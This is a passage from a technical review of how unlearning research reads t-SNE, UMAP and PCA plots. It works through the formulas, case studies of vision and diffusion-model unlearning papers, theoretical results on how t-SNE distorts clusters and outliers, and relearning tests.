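The width $\sigma_i$ depends on a setting called perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours given substantial probability. If a point's probability is spread equally over 30 others, its perplexity is 30. The researcher chooses one perplexity, often between 5 and 50, and the algorithm finds the width for each point that produces it, so points in denser regions get smaller widths. For each pair, t-SNE then averages the two probabilities and divides by the number of points to get $p_{ij}$.

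In the plot, where point $i$ is at $y_i$, the corresponding probability is

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \ne l}(1 + \lVert y_k - y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

This formula has a heavier tail than the first, meaning that it falls more slowly with distance. With $\sigma_i = 1$, the exponential is about 0.011 at a distance of 3, while $1/(1 + d^2)$ only falls to that value at a distance of 9.4. An original distance of 1 corresponds to 0.8 in the plot. Ignoring the scaling into probabilities, tripling the original distance from 1 to 3 therefore makes the plotted distance nearly twelve times as large. This makes room for many separate groups in the plane, but also exaggerates the gaps between them.

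Starting from an initial layout, t-SNE moves the points step by step to reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

$$\sum_{i \ne j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

A pair with $p = 0.01$ and $q = 0.001$ adds about 0.023 to the sum. If the values are reversed, it adds only about −0.002. The divergence therefore rises sharply when neighbours end up far apart, but changes much less when distant points end up close together.

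### UMAP

UMAP first builds a graph that connects each point to its $k$ nearest neighbours. The connection from point $i$ to neighbour $j$ at distance $d_{ij}$ has the weight

$$v_{j|i} = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\; d_{ij} - \rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the distance to the nearest neighbour. UMAP chooses $\sigma_i$ so that the weights add up to $\log_2 k$. With four neighbours at distances 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, the weights must sum to 2, and they come out at about 1, 0.57, 0.32 and 0.11. The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is. If two points give each other different weights $a$ and $b$, the combined weight is $a + b - ab$, so 0.57 and 0.32 become 0.71.

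UMAP then arranges the points in the plane. Connected points attract each other in proportion to the weight of their connection, and randomly chosen pairs of points repel each other. These forces reduce a cross-entropy loss, which is low when strongly connected points are close together and unconnected points are far apart.

The two main settings are the number of neighbours and the minimum distance. Increasing the number of neighbours shifts the emphasis from fine local structure to the broader arrangement. The minimum distance controls how tightly points can pack together in the plot, so a cluster's compactness partly reflects this setting.

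### Plotting two models

| | PCA | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it preserves | Directions of greatest variance | Near neighbours | The weighted neighbour graph |
| What is random | Nothing in the exact version, though an axis can flip | The starting layout, unless it comes from PCA | The choice of pairs during layout |
| Adding new points | Project them onto the same directions | The standard version needs a new run | Place them using their neighbours among the old points |

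Positions before and after unlearning can be compared only if both sets of representations are plotted in the same layout. A researcher can fit PCA or UMAP to the original model's representations and then add the unlearned model's representations to that plot, or run any of the three methods once on both sets together. Both approaches assume that the two models' dimensions still correspond, which is reasonable when unlearning started from the original model's weights. A model retrained from different random weights needs its own plot, and the two plots then show only which inputs each model groups together.

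### Forgotten images at the edge of their class

In their benchmark of vision transformers, Zhao and colleagues used PCA to plot images from four classes before and after unlearning with NegGrad+. The forget set consisted of individual images, so each class contained both forget and retain examples. Before unlearning, the forget images were inside compact class clusters. Afterwards they had moved out of the cluster cores, while the retain images mostly stayed.

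Zhao and colleagues call this a strong indication that the model had become less confident about the forget images. But confidence is a property of the output, which they also tested directly. On ViT-Small, their score for matching a retrained model's accuracy rose from 0.619 before unlearning to 0.931 after. The conclusion that unlearning worked is based on measurements like this one. In the plot, the forget images also seem to have moved individually, without their classes breaking up.

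The plot does not show whether the forget images moved to the right place, because the paper does not plot the retrained model. That model still classified about 69% of the forget images correctly, so we would expect many of them to stay near their class. The forget set combined the 1,000 images with the lowest estimated memorisation, 1,000 from the middle and the 1,000 with the highest. Retraining should mainly affect the highly memorised images, because classifying them correctly depends most on having trained on them. Marking the three groups separately would show whether unlearning did the same. It would also help to know how much of the variance the plot keeps, but the paper does not report this.

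### A scattered airplane class

*Graph Propagated Projection Unlearning* uses t-SNE to plot how its method, GPPU, changes a ResNet-18's representation of the CIFAR-10 airplane class. Before unlearning, airplanes form a compact cluster. Afterward, they spread out and partly overlap with nearby classes, especially vehicles, while most retained classes stay recognisably clustered. The paper describes the airplanes as a partially dispersed halo with a few stray points, and does not claim that the class has become noise. It does not report the t-SNE perplexity setting used for the plot.

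The worse cluster scores after unlearning support the claim that the classes became less distinct, but the claim that airplanes now overlap with vehicles is based on the plot. In the full space, the airplane centroid moved away from the vehicle classes, so the airplanes could overlap with them only by spreading out a good deal. Counting how many of each airplane's nearest neighbours in the full space are vehicles would test for overlap without a plot.

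The paper's strongest conclusion, that GPPU irreversibly destroys the linear structure of the class, is based on a probe, a new linear classifier trained on the frozen features. The probe recognised 95.1% of airplanes using the original model's features, 16.4% after SalUn and 10.2% after GPPU. On CIFAR-100, the figures for the removed class were 87.5%, 10.4% and 1.1%.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Gao and colleagues, whose probes on CIFAR-10 recognised 93% of the forgotten class after SalUn and 77% in a network that had never been trained on it. If the GPPU result is right, airplanes became much harder for a probe to recognise than a class the network had never been trained on. The t-SNE plot shows a loose but visible group of airplanes, which suggests a milder change. The GPPU paper does not describe the probe's training in enough detail to explain the difference, so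 its claim that the removal is irreversible needs independent confirmation.

### Side-by-side plots in the Unlearning Comparator

The Unlearning Comparator, Lee and colleagues' visual tool, draws side-by-side UMAP plots of two image classifiers, using the layer before the output. Users can highlight the whole forget class or only the images in it that the model still recognises. Pointing at an image in one plot marks the same image in the other, and clicking it shows the picture and both models' confidence in each class. Lee and colleagues chose UMAP because it is reputed to preserve global structure better than t-SNE, which should help users find scattered forget images.

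Two unlearning researchers used the tool for a week to compare five methods on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They began with retrained models. When frogs were missing from the training data, the model placed them among birds, cats and deer, and when dogs were missing, it placed most of them among cats. The unlearning methods produced different pictures:

- Fine-tuning and SCRUB moved the forget class in roughly the same way as retraining.
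- Gradient ascent scattered it over the whole plot and also displaced some retained images.
- Random relabelling and SalUn left it in a distinct cluster.

CKA measurements support the last two observations. At one late layer, CKA for the forget class fell to 0.246 after gradient ascent but was still 0.822 after SalUn. This fits the view that relabelling methods mainly change the last layers.

The resemblance between SCRUB's models and retrained ones is more doubtful. The audit by Yong and colleagues and the nearest-neighbour test by Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues both found them clearly different. The researchers using the tool had tuned each method's settings first, which may explain part of the disagreement. But they judged similarity by eye, and plots that look alike can still differ in detail.

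The plots were more useful as a source of ideas. They showed the forget class merging with its neighbours after retraining, which led the researchers to build a method called Guided Unlearning. The method gives each forget image the label that the original model ranked second and mixes these images into the final round of training. It also resets the later layers and applies gradient ascent.

They tested the idea with a privacy score based on how well an attacker can distinguish the unlearned model's outputs from a retrained model's. A score of 1 means the attacker cannot tell them apart. Adding the relabelled images to the last stage raised the score from 0.559 to 0.743 with automobiles as the forget class, and from 0.751 to 0.806 with deer. These scores are decent evidence that the idea helps, although they cover only two classes and include no measure of variation between runs. The final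 UMAP plot shows only that the two models look similar, and Lee and colleagues warn that such projections can distort the original structure.

### Separating styles and objects in an image generator

*Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) makes the most elaborate use of UMAP. Its method, SAEParate, removes styles and objects from the pictures made by the diffusion model Stable Diffusion, without changing the model's weights.

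It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. For an activation $x$, it computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. The autoencoder then keeps only the largest values in $z$ and reconstructs $x$ from them. In the object experiments, it has 20,480 features and keeps about 32 per activation.

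To remove dogs, the method finds features that make up a larger share of the total activation in dog pictures than in other pictures. A feature with 5% of the activation in dog pictures and 1% elsewhere scores 0.04. While the model generates a picture, the method multiplies the top-scoring features by a negative number whenever they are unusually active, then converts the result back into an ordinary activation.

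An earlier method, SAeUron, works the same way but trains its autoencoder mainly to reconstruct activations accurately. Related concepts can then share features, so suppressing "dogs in cartoon style" can also spoil flowers in cartoon style. SAEParate adds a contrastive loss to separate the concepts. For each picture, it averages the features over image positions, giving more weight to positions that the generator associates with the concept's words, and scales the average to length 1. Let $c_{ik}$ be the cosine similarity between pictures $i$ and $k$. If pictures $i$ and $j$ show the same concept, the loss is

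$$\log \sum_{k \neq i} \exp\left(\frac{c_{ik} - c_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

where the sum covers all the other pictures and $\tau = 0.07$. Suppose the same-concept picture has a cosine of 0.9 with picture $i$, and the only other picture, of a different concept, has a cosine of 0.8. The loss is then 0.21. If the other cosine falls to 0.2, the loss almost disappears.

When the target combines a style and an object, pictures that share only one of the two count four times as much in the sum. This raises the loss in the first case to 0.67, so training penalizes these partial matches more. SAEParate also gives the encoder an extra nonlinear layer, which makes overlapping concepts easier to separate.

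Kim and colleagues tested the method on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 objects. Classifiers judge whether the generated pictures still show the target and whether other concepts survive. These are the results, in per cent, for 50 combinations of style and object:

| Method | Target removed | Same style, other objects kept | Same object, other styles kept | Unrelated pictures kept |
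|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 42.2 | 62.5 | 70.9 | 87.3 |
| SAeUron | 63.0 | 17.0 | 75.8 | 71.9 |
| SAEParate | 94.1 | 93.5 | 91.7 | 98.8 |

SAEParate improves on SAeUron by a large margin where shared features should cause trouble. For single objects, it raised removal from 78.8% to 95.2% and kept other objects and styles about as well as SAeUron. When five objects had to be removed one after another, retention fell to 5% with SAeUron but only to 88% with SAEParate. Kim and colleagues tuned the number of features and the strength of suppression separately for each combination, but one strong setting for all of them still removed about 95% of targets and kept about 84% of related pictures.

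### What the UMAP plots add

The UMAP plots show the autoencoder's features, coloured by concept. The colours overlap a good deal for SAeUron's autoencoder but form clear groups for SAEParate. Kim and colleagues conclude that SAEParate separates concepts better and therefore interferes less with the ones it should keep.

The plots depict the features before any suppression, so they cannot show that a concept is gone. They also use largely the same prompts as the training data, and the contrastive loss directly rewards this kind of grouping. Clear groups are therefore a sign that training worked, but only weak evidence of how the features would group on new prompts. A separate experiment tests generalisation better by training the autoencoder on only 25 of the 50 styles. SAEParate removed 73% of the unseen styles, compared with 51% for SAeUron.

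Two measures accompany the plots. "Cluster rate" measures how well concept centroids assign pictures to the right concept. "Centroid margin" measures how similar the centroids are to one another, so lower values mean better separation. Kim and colleagues do not give formulas for either. The table compares six autoencoders trained on an eighth of the prompts. In "Matryoshka" training, nested subsets of the features must each reconstruct the activation.

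| Autoencoder | Objects removed (%) | Cluster rate | Centroid margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 58.1 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Extra layer only | 47.6 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Matryoshka | 81.2 | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| Contrastive loss only | 83.8 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| SAEParate with Matryoshka | 93.1 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| SAEParate | 95.6 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

If the cluster rate is the share of pictures closest to their own concept's centroid, SAeUron's autoencoder already placed 93% of them correctly. The overlapping colours in its plot would then make the concepts look more mixed than they were.

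The centroid margin predicts removal poorly. The contrastive loss alone barely changed the margin but raised removal by 26 percentage points, while the extra layer alone improved the margin but made removal worse. The cluster rate follows removal more closely, although most of the differences are only a few hundredths.

A more relevant number is the overlap between the features selected for different objects, because the method suppresses those features. Kim and colleagues report that this overlap fell to zero with SAEParate, whereas SAeUron often selected the same features for several objects. This supports their explanation more directly than the UMAP plots do. But a feature selected only for dogs may also be somewhat active in pictures of cats.

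Good separation also does not guarantee removal. In an experiment on nudity, SAEParate had a cluster rate of 1.00 for features of naked women, naked men and ordinary pictures. After it suppressed the features for naked women, a detector still found 89 exposed female body parts, down from 340.

The concepts also remain in the generator, whose weights never change. An attack that optimises the prompt to bring back a removed object reduced SAEParate's removal rate from 94.9% to 49.7%. SAeUron's rate fell further, from 83.7% to 34.2%, so better separation may have helped. But about half of the attacked prompts still produced the object with SAEParate, and anyone who can switch off the autoencoder gets the original model back.

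## What a two-dimensional plot cannot show

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that a t-SNE plot can show two separate islands of points even when the model's representations don't form two well-separated clusters. Their results also undermine other common readings of such plots, for example that a wide gap means strong separation or that a merged island means a lost concept.

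### Two islands

The proof changes the data by adding the same constant $C$ to the squared distance between every pair of points. In the formula for $p_{j|i}$, this multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels. The probabilities stay the same, so t-SNE can produce the same plots.

We can build such a dataset by giving each point an extra coordinate of its own, which is $\sqrt{C/2}$ for that point and zero for all the others. Any two points then differ in two extra coordinates, which together add $C$ to their squared distance.

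In the earlier example, two pairs of points on a line, at 0 and 1 and at 2.5 and 3.5, had a silhouette of 0.58. With $C = 100$, the distance within each pair rises from 1 to 10.05, and the largest distance between the pairs rises from 3.5 to 10.59. All four points are now almost equally far apart, so the silhouette falls to 0.03. A t-SNE plot does not show this change.

Theorem 3 of the paper generalises this. For any dataset, any grouping of its points and any fraction $\epsilon$, there is an "impostor" dataset whose silhouette is $\epsilon$ times the original's, yet t-SNE can converge to the same layouts for both at every perplexity. By Corollary 4, even a plot with a perfect silhouette of 1 can come from data with a silhouette as close to zero as we like.

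Bergam and colleagues built an impostor version of a real dataset of 2,638 cells with 50 measurements each. They shrank all the squared distances between cells, added 1 to each and computed a set of points with those new squared distances. The t-SNE plots of the real and impostor data were nearly indistinguishable. The UMAP plots also had similar clusters, but in different positions.

An exact impostor needs nearly as many dimensions as there are points, so one for 10,000 test images would not fit in a 512-dimensional layer. But independent noise in many dimensions has a similar effect, because it adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. Bergam and colleagues drew points from two normal distributions in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions rose, the distances between points became more similar, but the t-SNE plot changed little.

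The islands may still be real, however. An impostor preserves the order of the distances, so every point keeps the same nearest neighbours. The silhouette can be near zero even when a linear classifier can easily tell the classes apart. The theorem does rule out using the plot to judge how large the distances between clusters are relative to the distances within them.

Class labels make the islands more informative. The algorithm never uses the labels, so if nearly all the airplanes land in one island and few other images do, chance is an unlikely explanation. An island in an unlabelled plot is much weaker evidence. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points at equal distances from one another and changed the distances by about 1%. t-SNE drew very different pictures depending on the changes. They prove that data arbitrarily close to equidistant can yield every layout t-SNE can produce. They chose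 these changes deliberately, so the result does not show what ordinary noise tends to do.

### A wider gap

The proof of Corollary 4 contains a case simple enough to calculate. Put half the points in one place and half in another, a distance of 1 away. The best t-SNE layout also has two places, with a gap of

$$\sqrt{e^{1/(2\sigma^2)} - 1}$$

The perplexity determines $\sigma$. With 100 points in each place, the gap is about 3 at a perplexity of 135 and about 1 at a perplexity of 188. As the perplexity falls towards 99, the gap grows without limit, although the data do not change. Researchers normally use lower perplexities than these, but the choice of perplexity affects the plot at ordinary settings too. *Current best practices in single‐cell RNA‐seq analysis*, a tutorial from 2019, warns that even the number of clusters in a t-SNE plot can depend strongly on the perplexity.

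The algorithm also discards the overall scale of the data. If unlearning doubled every distance in a layer, the plots before and after could be identical.

A two-dimensional plot can also rank the distances between classes wrongly. Under neural collapse, a classifier's class means are all equally far apart. At most three points in a plane can be equally far apart, so a plot of ten such classes must put some pairs closer together than others. A forget class that appears next to trucks may therefore be no closer to them in the model's representation than to any other class.

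A t-SNE plot can also understate how far an outlier lies from the other points. Bergam and colleagues define a point's outlier number as the width of the widest empty strip separating it from all the other points, divided by the greatest distance between any two of those others, or by 1 if that distance is smaller than 1. They show in Theorem 9 that, with many points, this number is at most about 3.3 in any layout where t-SNE can settle, however extreme the outlier is in the data.

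The limit exists because t-SNE gives every point the same total probability, divided among the other points, even if they are all far away. The layout can match this only by placing the point fairly close to some of them. In the experiments, outlier numbers in t-SNE plots seldom exceeded 0.2. When Bergam and colleagues plotted 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records with the rest, while PCA kept most of the fraudulent ones apart. UMAP also hid distant outliers and often placed them deep inside clusters.

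A few forget images that an unlearning method has pushed very far could therefore look ordinary in such a plot. If the method moves a whole class, the class's images remain one another's neighbours and usually form a separate cluster, but the distance to that cluster in the plot is a poor measure of how far they moved.

### A merged island

t-SNE can fail to show clusters that exist in the data, and adding a single point can be enough to cause this. Unlearning papers often treat the disappearance of a class's cluster from the plot as a sign of forgetting, but it may not mean the model has forgotten the class.

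Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two normal distributions in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clear clusters. They then added one "poison" point at the mean of all the data, and the clusters disappeared from the plot. The same thing happened with 5,000 points. The PCA plot hardly changed.

In high dimensions, the mean is closer to most points than they are to one another. If each of the 2,000 coordinates has a variance of 1, two points in the same cluster are typically $\sqrt{4000} \approx 63$ apart. When the clusters are not too far apart, a typical point is only about $\sqrt{2000} \approx 45$ from the mean. The poison point, at the mean, becomes the nearest neighbour of almost every point and takes up much of the probability that would otherwise hold each cluster together.

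Theorem 7 covers the extreme case of a perplexity of 1, using two datasets. One has a silhouette of 0 for every possible grouping, and the other has a silhouette of 0.42. When one point is added to each, t-SNE has exactly the same loss for both. A perplexity of 1 is unrealistic, but the experiments found similar damage at typical settings.

Plots of real text data were vulnerable too, although disrupting them took more points. Bergam and colleagues used a language model to represent 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics as vectors of 1,024 numbers. Adding 220 poison points between the clusters could halve the silhouette score of the original articles in the plot. Adding 1,100 distant outliers instead did not make the clusters less distinct.

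An unlearning method could create poison points by accident. If it pulls forget images towards the average of all classes, they may become close neighbours of many retained images. The retained classes might then appear to merge in the plot even though they are as separate as before. This is a conjecture, but it is easy to test by redoing the plot without the forget images.

The problem also occurs in real data. Bergam and colleagues report that Yang, Chen and Corander showed in 2021 that t-SNE fails to display the clusters in several well-clustered datasets, even after reasonable tuning.

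PCA misses a concept that lies along a direction of low variance. In the earlier example, a probe misclassified only 0.6% of points. If that example had a second noisy coordinate, with a standard deviation of 8, a two-dimensional PCA plot would keep 99.96% of the variance. It would still show the forget and retain groups completely mixed, because the only coordinate that separates them accounts for the other 0.04%. t-SNE and UMAP can miss the concept too, because the noisy coordinates largely determine which points are neighbours.

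*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of turmeric plants in which PCA on chemical measurements could not clearly distinguish three species. A method that uses the species labels to choose its directions, with seven components instead of two, classified all three. The measurements contained the information needed to tell the species apart, but the directions of greatest variance did not capture it.

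Even when the plot is accurate, a merged cluster is ambiguous, because a probe can recognise much of a class in a model retrained without it.

### Before and after

Many papers show one plot of the original model and another of the unlearned model for readers to compare. If each plot comes from a separate t-SNE or UMAP run, a class can move just because the algorithm produced a different layout.

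If we fit PCA to the original model and plot the unlearned model's representations on the same axes, the plot can hide what changed. Suppose the third number in the toy classifier, which the head ignores, is zero for every input before unlearning and 50 for the airplanes afterwards. The third number has no variance in the original model, so PCA's two axes exclude it and the airplanes appear exactly where they were before. Fitting PCA to both models' representations together shows the change clearly, because the third number then accounts for 98% of the variance.

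A joint fit can also exaggerate a change. If unlearning adds the same large vector to every representation, for forget and retain inputs alike, a joint t-SNE or UMAP plot may show the two models as separate groups of points, even though the classes are arranged the same way within each model. Centring each model on its own retain centroid before plotting removes this shift, and the researcher can report its size separately.

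### The same picture from every seed

t-SNE and UMAP involve random choices, so careful researchers run them again with a different random seed. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, tested how much this reveals. They ran UMAP on 31 datasets with its default settings, 1,000 times on each dataset with fewer than 100,000 points and less often on the larger ones. To compare two plots, they shifted, rotated and scaled one to match the other as closely as possible and measured the remaining difference.

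The plots were much more stable for some datasets than for others. For a set of points arranged in circles, the number of visible clusters and outliers changed from run to run. Two analysts using the same data and settings could therefore disagree about how many groups there were. Plotting each point at its median position over many runs showed the clusters in the original data.

A plot can also show structure that isn't in the data, which is harder to notice. Nylund and colleagues also plotted points drawn from a single three-dimensional normal distribution, which has no clusters. The UMAP plot showed denser and sparser areas that reflected only random variation in the sample. Yet the plot was extremely stable, and the median of 1,000 runs looked almost identical to a single run.

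A new seed changes the algorithm's random choices but not the data, so every run can fit the same accidental pattern. To test for this, Nylund and colleagues also varied the data by adding noise or by plotting random subsets of the points. Adding 1% or 5% noise reduced the overfitting without much effect on standard measures of plot quality. More noise made the plots preserve each point's immediate neighbourhood less well but improved several measures of the overall arrangement.

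The same check would suit unlearning plots. If a cluster of airplane images appears with every seed but disappears when the researcher plots a random half of the test images, it is not a dependable feature of the model. A cluster that appears in both tests is more credible, but its distance from other clusters is still hard to interpret, because the plot can distort distances in the same way on every run.

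Nylund and colleagues suggest several ways to show the variation. One is to draw an ellipse around each point's average position, large enough to cover most of its positions across runs. Another is to print several plots, evenly spaced from the most typical to the most unusual, which prevents the researcher from picking the run that best fits the paper's argument. They have not yet tested which display helps readers most.

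### How scientists read these plots

Cashman and colleagues reviewed 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business that had plotted data after reducing its dimensions. They counted what the papers used the plots for:

| Reading of the plot | Papers (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Comparing several clusters | 46 |
| Giving meaning to regions or axes | 34 |
| Relating positions to another variable | 29 |
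| Describing a single cluster | 23 |
| Pointing out outliers | 5 |

These are counts of uses rather than mistakes. Cashman and colleagues describe misuse as common but do not say how many papers made each error. They found that researchers widely used PCA to look for clusters, although earlier comparisons had found t-SNE and UMAP more suitable for this. Researchers also commonly interpreted distances between clusters in plots that don't preserve those distances. Some papers drew boxes or ellipses around clusters, or treated the four quadrants of a plot as four groups.

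They also object to statistical tests on reduced data, which they found in several papers. The problem is most serious when the groups in the test come from the plot itself. Suppose we draw 100 numbers from one normal distribution, call the lower half group A and the upper half group B, and run a t-test on the difference between their means. The t-statistic is about 13, far above the usual threshold for significance, even though all the numbers came from the same distribution. The test is valid only if we choose the groups without looking at the numbers, but here we used the same numbers to choose the groups and to test the difference, which statisticians call double dipping.

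Forget and retain labels exist before anyone makes a plot, so testing those two groups avoids this error. But t-SNE and UMAP use all the points to position each one, so a test that treats the plotted positions as independent measurements can still mislead. If a researcher notices a small cluster of leftover airplanes in a plot, testing whether they differ from the other airplanes requires new images.

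Researchers most often used the plots to confirm that their measurements could distinguish known categories. They coloured the points by category and treated visible separation as proof. Cashman and colleagues suggest training a classifier instead, because it can use all the dimensions. The same applies to unlearning, where a probe tests more directly than a plot whether the model still distinguishes a concept.

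Researchers may also rely on a plot more than they intend to. Hatami and colleagues call their t-SNE figure only a qualitative check and say their main evidence is quantitative. Yet they cite the figure when they write that DAMP removes the forget class's representations from the network's layers, and in its caption they say that DAMP's layout is closer to the retrained model's than those of several other methods. DAMP's selectivity scores may support these claims, but the figure adds little support.

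### The dispute in single-cell biology

The best-known argument about such plots comes from single-cell genomics, where researchers measure thousands of genes in each of many cells. They routinely plot the results with t-SNE or UMAP to look for cell types. *Current best practices in single‐cell RNA‐seq analysis* recommended UMAP as best for exploring data without a particular biological question in mind.

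Chari and Pachter (2023) argue in *The specious art of single-cell genomics* that reducing data from hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two inevitably distorts it significantly, and that the resulting plots do more harm than good even in exploratory work. They compared the usual plots with ones that force the data into the shape of an elephant. They recommend choosing a projection to test a specific hypothesis instead.

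Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, replied that this conclusion relied on inadequate measures of quality. They agreed that t-SNE and UMAP do not preserve high-dimensional distances. But measures of how well a plot preserves neighbourhoods and classes distinguish t-SNE and UMAP plots from an elephant-shaped one, and show that these plots can provide useful biological information.

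The two sides therefore agree on what matters most for claims of separation, since Lause and colleagues' defence does not support using a plot to measure how far unlearning has moved a class. It supports using a plot to see which images have similar neighbours, or whether a class still occupies its own region.

The defence also has theoretical grounds. Bergam and colleagues cite earlier work proving that t-SNE shows compact, well-separated clusters as clusters. This guarantee requires strong separation, which the datasets in Yang and colleagues' study did not have. Bergam and colleagues also point out that ignoring a constant added to every squared distance can be useful because it filters out some high-dimensional noise. Starting t-SNE from a PCA layout can help with the broad arrangement of clusters, although the loss does little to preserve large distances.

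Plots don't always preserve even neighbourhoods. In a separate 2026 paper, the same three authors give theoretical evidence that any method for plotting data in a fixed number of dimensions must misrepresent them for almost all datasets. Real representations are far from arbitrary, so a particular plot may still be quite faithful. A researcher can check by counting how many of each point's nearest neighbours in the original space remain among its nearest neighbours in the plot.

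The plots are also useful for generating hypotheses, as the trial of the Unlearning Comparator showed. A misleading plot would have wasted some of the researchers' time, but it would not have changed the privacy score they used to test their idea.

### Checking an unlearning plot

The original and unlearned models should appear in one joint plot, with marks that distinguish them. The separate plot of a retrained model should use the same settings and images. Ideally, the researcher should plot two or more retrained models to show how much they differ from one another.

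The researcher should then repeat each plot with several seeds, values of perplexity or number of neighbours, and random subsets of the images. The paper should report these settings and show more than one result. Cashman and colleagues found that papers often left out such settings, so readers could not tell whether the authors had tried several and kept the most convincing picture.

Shuffling the labels shows how much apparent grouping is due to chance. Ordinary t-SNE and UMAP do not use labels, so the points stay where they are and only the colours change. If a shuffled "airplane" class seems to form a loose group near the edge, a similar group with the true labels is weak evidence of real grouping. When an earlier step uses labels, as in the contrastive training of SAEParate's autoencoder, the researcher has to shuffle them before that step, then rerun it and everything after it.

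To check whether a plot shows false clusters, the researcher can generate random points with the same mean and covariance as the real representations but no clusters, and plot them with the same settings. Any clusters that appear in that plot come from the method or from sampling noise. Shuffling the labels cannot reveal false clusters, because it doesn't change the layout.

Finally, every claim about separation needs a measurement in the original space:

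| Claim based on the plot | Measurement in the original space |
|---|---|
| The forget class still has its own island | Share of each forget image's nearest neighbours that belong to the forget class |
| The forget class has merged with trucks | Share of its nearest neighbours that are trucks |
| The forget class has moved further away | Distance between centroids relative to spread, on images not used to compute the centroids |
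| The forget class has scattered | Average distance from its own centroid, compared with the same figure for retained classes |
| The concept can no longer be read | Accuracy of a new probe, compared with a probe on a retrained model |

The neighbour counts are easy to interpret because the level expected by chance is known. If airplanes make up 1,000 of 10,000 test images and a model mixes all the classes completely, about 10% of an airplane's neighbours will be airplanes. A share of 90% would mean that the class is still largely intact, even if the plot shows it scattered. But a share of 10% would not prove that the concept is gone, because distances in the full space, like those in a plot, may not reveal a low-variance direction.

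## Whether the measures predict what the model does later

The measures covered so far describe a model immediately after unlearning. But developers may later fine-tune the model for new tasks, or someone may train it again on the forgotten material. An internal difference that had no effect on outputs could then start to affect them. Researchers check for this with relearning tests, which briefly retrain the model on a small amount of the data it was meant to forget, and with transfer tests, which reuse its representations for a new task.

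### How quickly a forgotten class returns

Yong and colleagues ran a relearning test on models from their CIFAR-10 audit. They trained each model on five airplane images and counted the epochs until it recognised at least 90% of the airplanes in the test set. The last two columns of the table give CKA with retrained models on the forget set and a linear probe's accuracy on airplanes, both measured before relearning.

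| Model | Runs that recovered | Epochs needed | Retained accuracy at recovery (%) | Forget CKA | Probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58 | 0.80 | 45 |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83 | 0.60 | 70 |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78 | 0.63 | 70 |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0 | 0.52 | 46 |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – | 0.09 | 75 |

The retrained models had never trained on airplanes, so their row shows how long it takes to learn the class from five images. The models unlearned with SSD and POUR-D learned it sooner and still classified most retained images correctly. This is reasonable evidence that both methods left behind something that made airplanes easier to learn.

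Forget-set CKA does not predict the speed of recovery. POUR-D was slightly more similar to the retrained models than SSD was, yet it relearned airplanes sooner. Amnesiac is a more serious exception because it was by far the least similar to the retrained models, yet it never relearned airplanes within the test's limit. Probe scores do not predict the speed of recovery either. SSD and POUR-D had the same score, and airplanes were most readable in Amnesiac. SCRUB scored level with retraining, although it recovered about ten times as fast.

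One of the audit's other diagnostics, retain-set CKA, does put four of the models in the same order as their recovery times. It rises from 0.82 for SCRUB to 0.89 for POUR-D, 0.90 for SSD and 0.93 for a retrained model. But Amnesiac has the lowest CKA, 0.79, and did not recover first. The match among the other four may also be luck, since there is about a 23% chance that at least one of six unrelated diagnostics would rank four models correctly.

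The recovery score is flawed because a model that labels every image "airplane" recognises 100% of airplanes, and training only on airplanes encourages this. SCRUB's retained accuracy of zero suggests that this happened. Yong and colleagues say that recovery speed should be read together with retained accuracy. If recovery also required at least 75% retained accuracy, the successful SSD and POUR-D runs would still count, but SCRUB and all the retrained models would fail at the point where they reached the airplane threshold. This would strengthen the case against SSD and POUR-D, and SCRUB's very fast recovery would no longer count.

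Failure to recover is also hard to interpret, because three of the ten retrained models, which never learned airplanes, failed too. All three Amnesiac runs failed, which would happen about 3% of the time if Amnesiac had the same 30% failure rate. Airplanes are therefore probably harder to relearn after Amnesiac than to learn for the first time, even though a probe can still detect the class from the model's activations.

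### Why equal outputs can diverge

Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) explain in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* how a hidden difference between models can affect later training. A training step on the head adds a multiple of the example's representation to each row of the head's weight matrix. This changes the output for another input in proportion to the dot product of the two inputs' representations. If this dot product differs between two models, the same step changes their outputs by different amounts.

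Suppose a retrained model represents two airplanes as $(3, 1, 0)$ and $(4, 1, 0)$, and an unlearned model represents them as $(3, 1, 7)$ and $(4, 1, 7)$. If both models use the same head and it ignores the third number, their outputs are identical. The dot product of the two airplanes is 13 in the retrained model and $13 + 49 = 62$ in the unlearned one. One training step on the first airplane therefore changes the second airplane's scores almost five times as much in the unlearned model. A bird at $(1, 3, 0)$ has a dot product of 6 with the first airplane either way, so its scores change by the same amount in both models.

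Proposition 3.1 adds up these differences over all examples:

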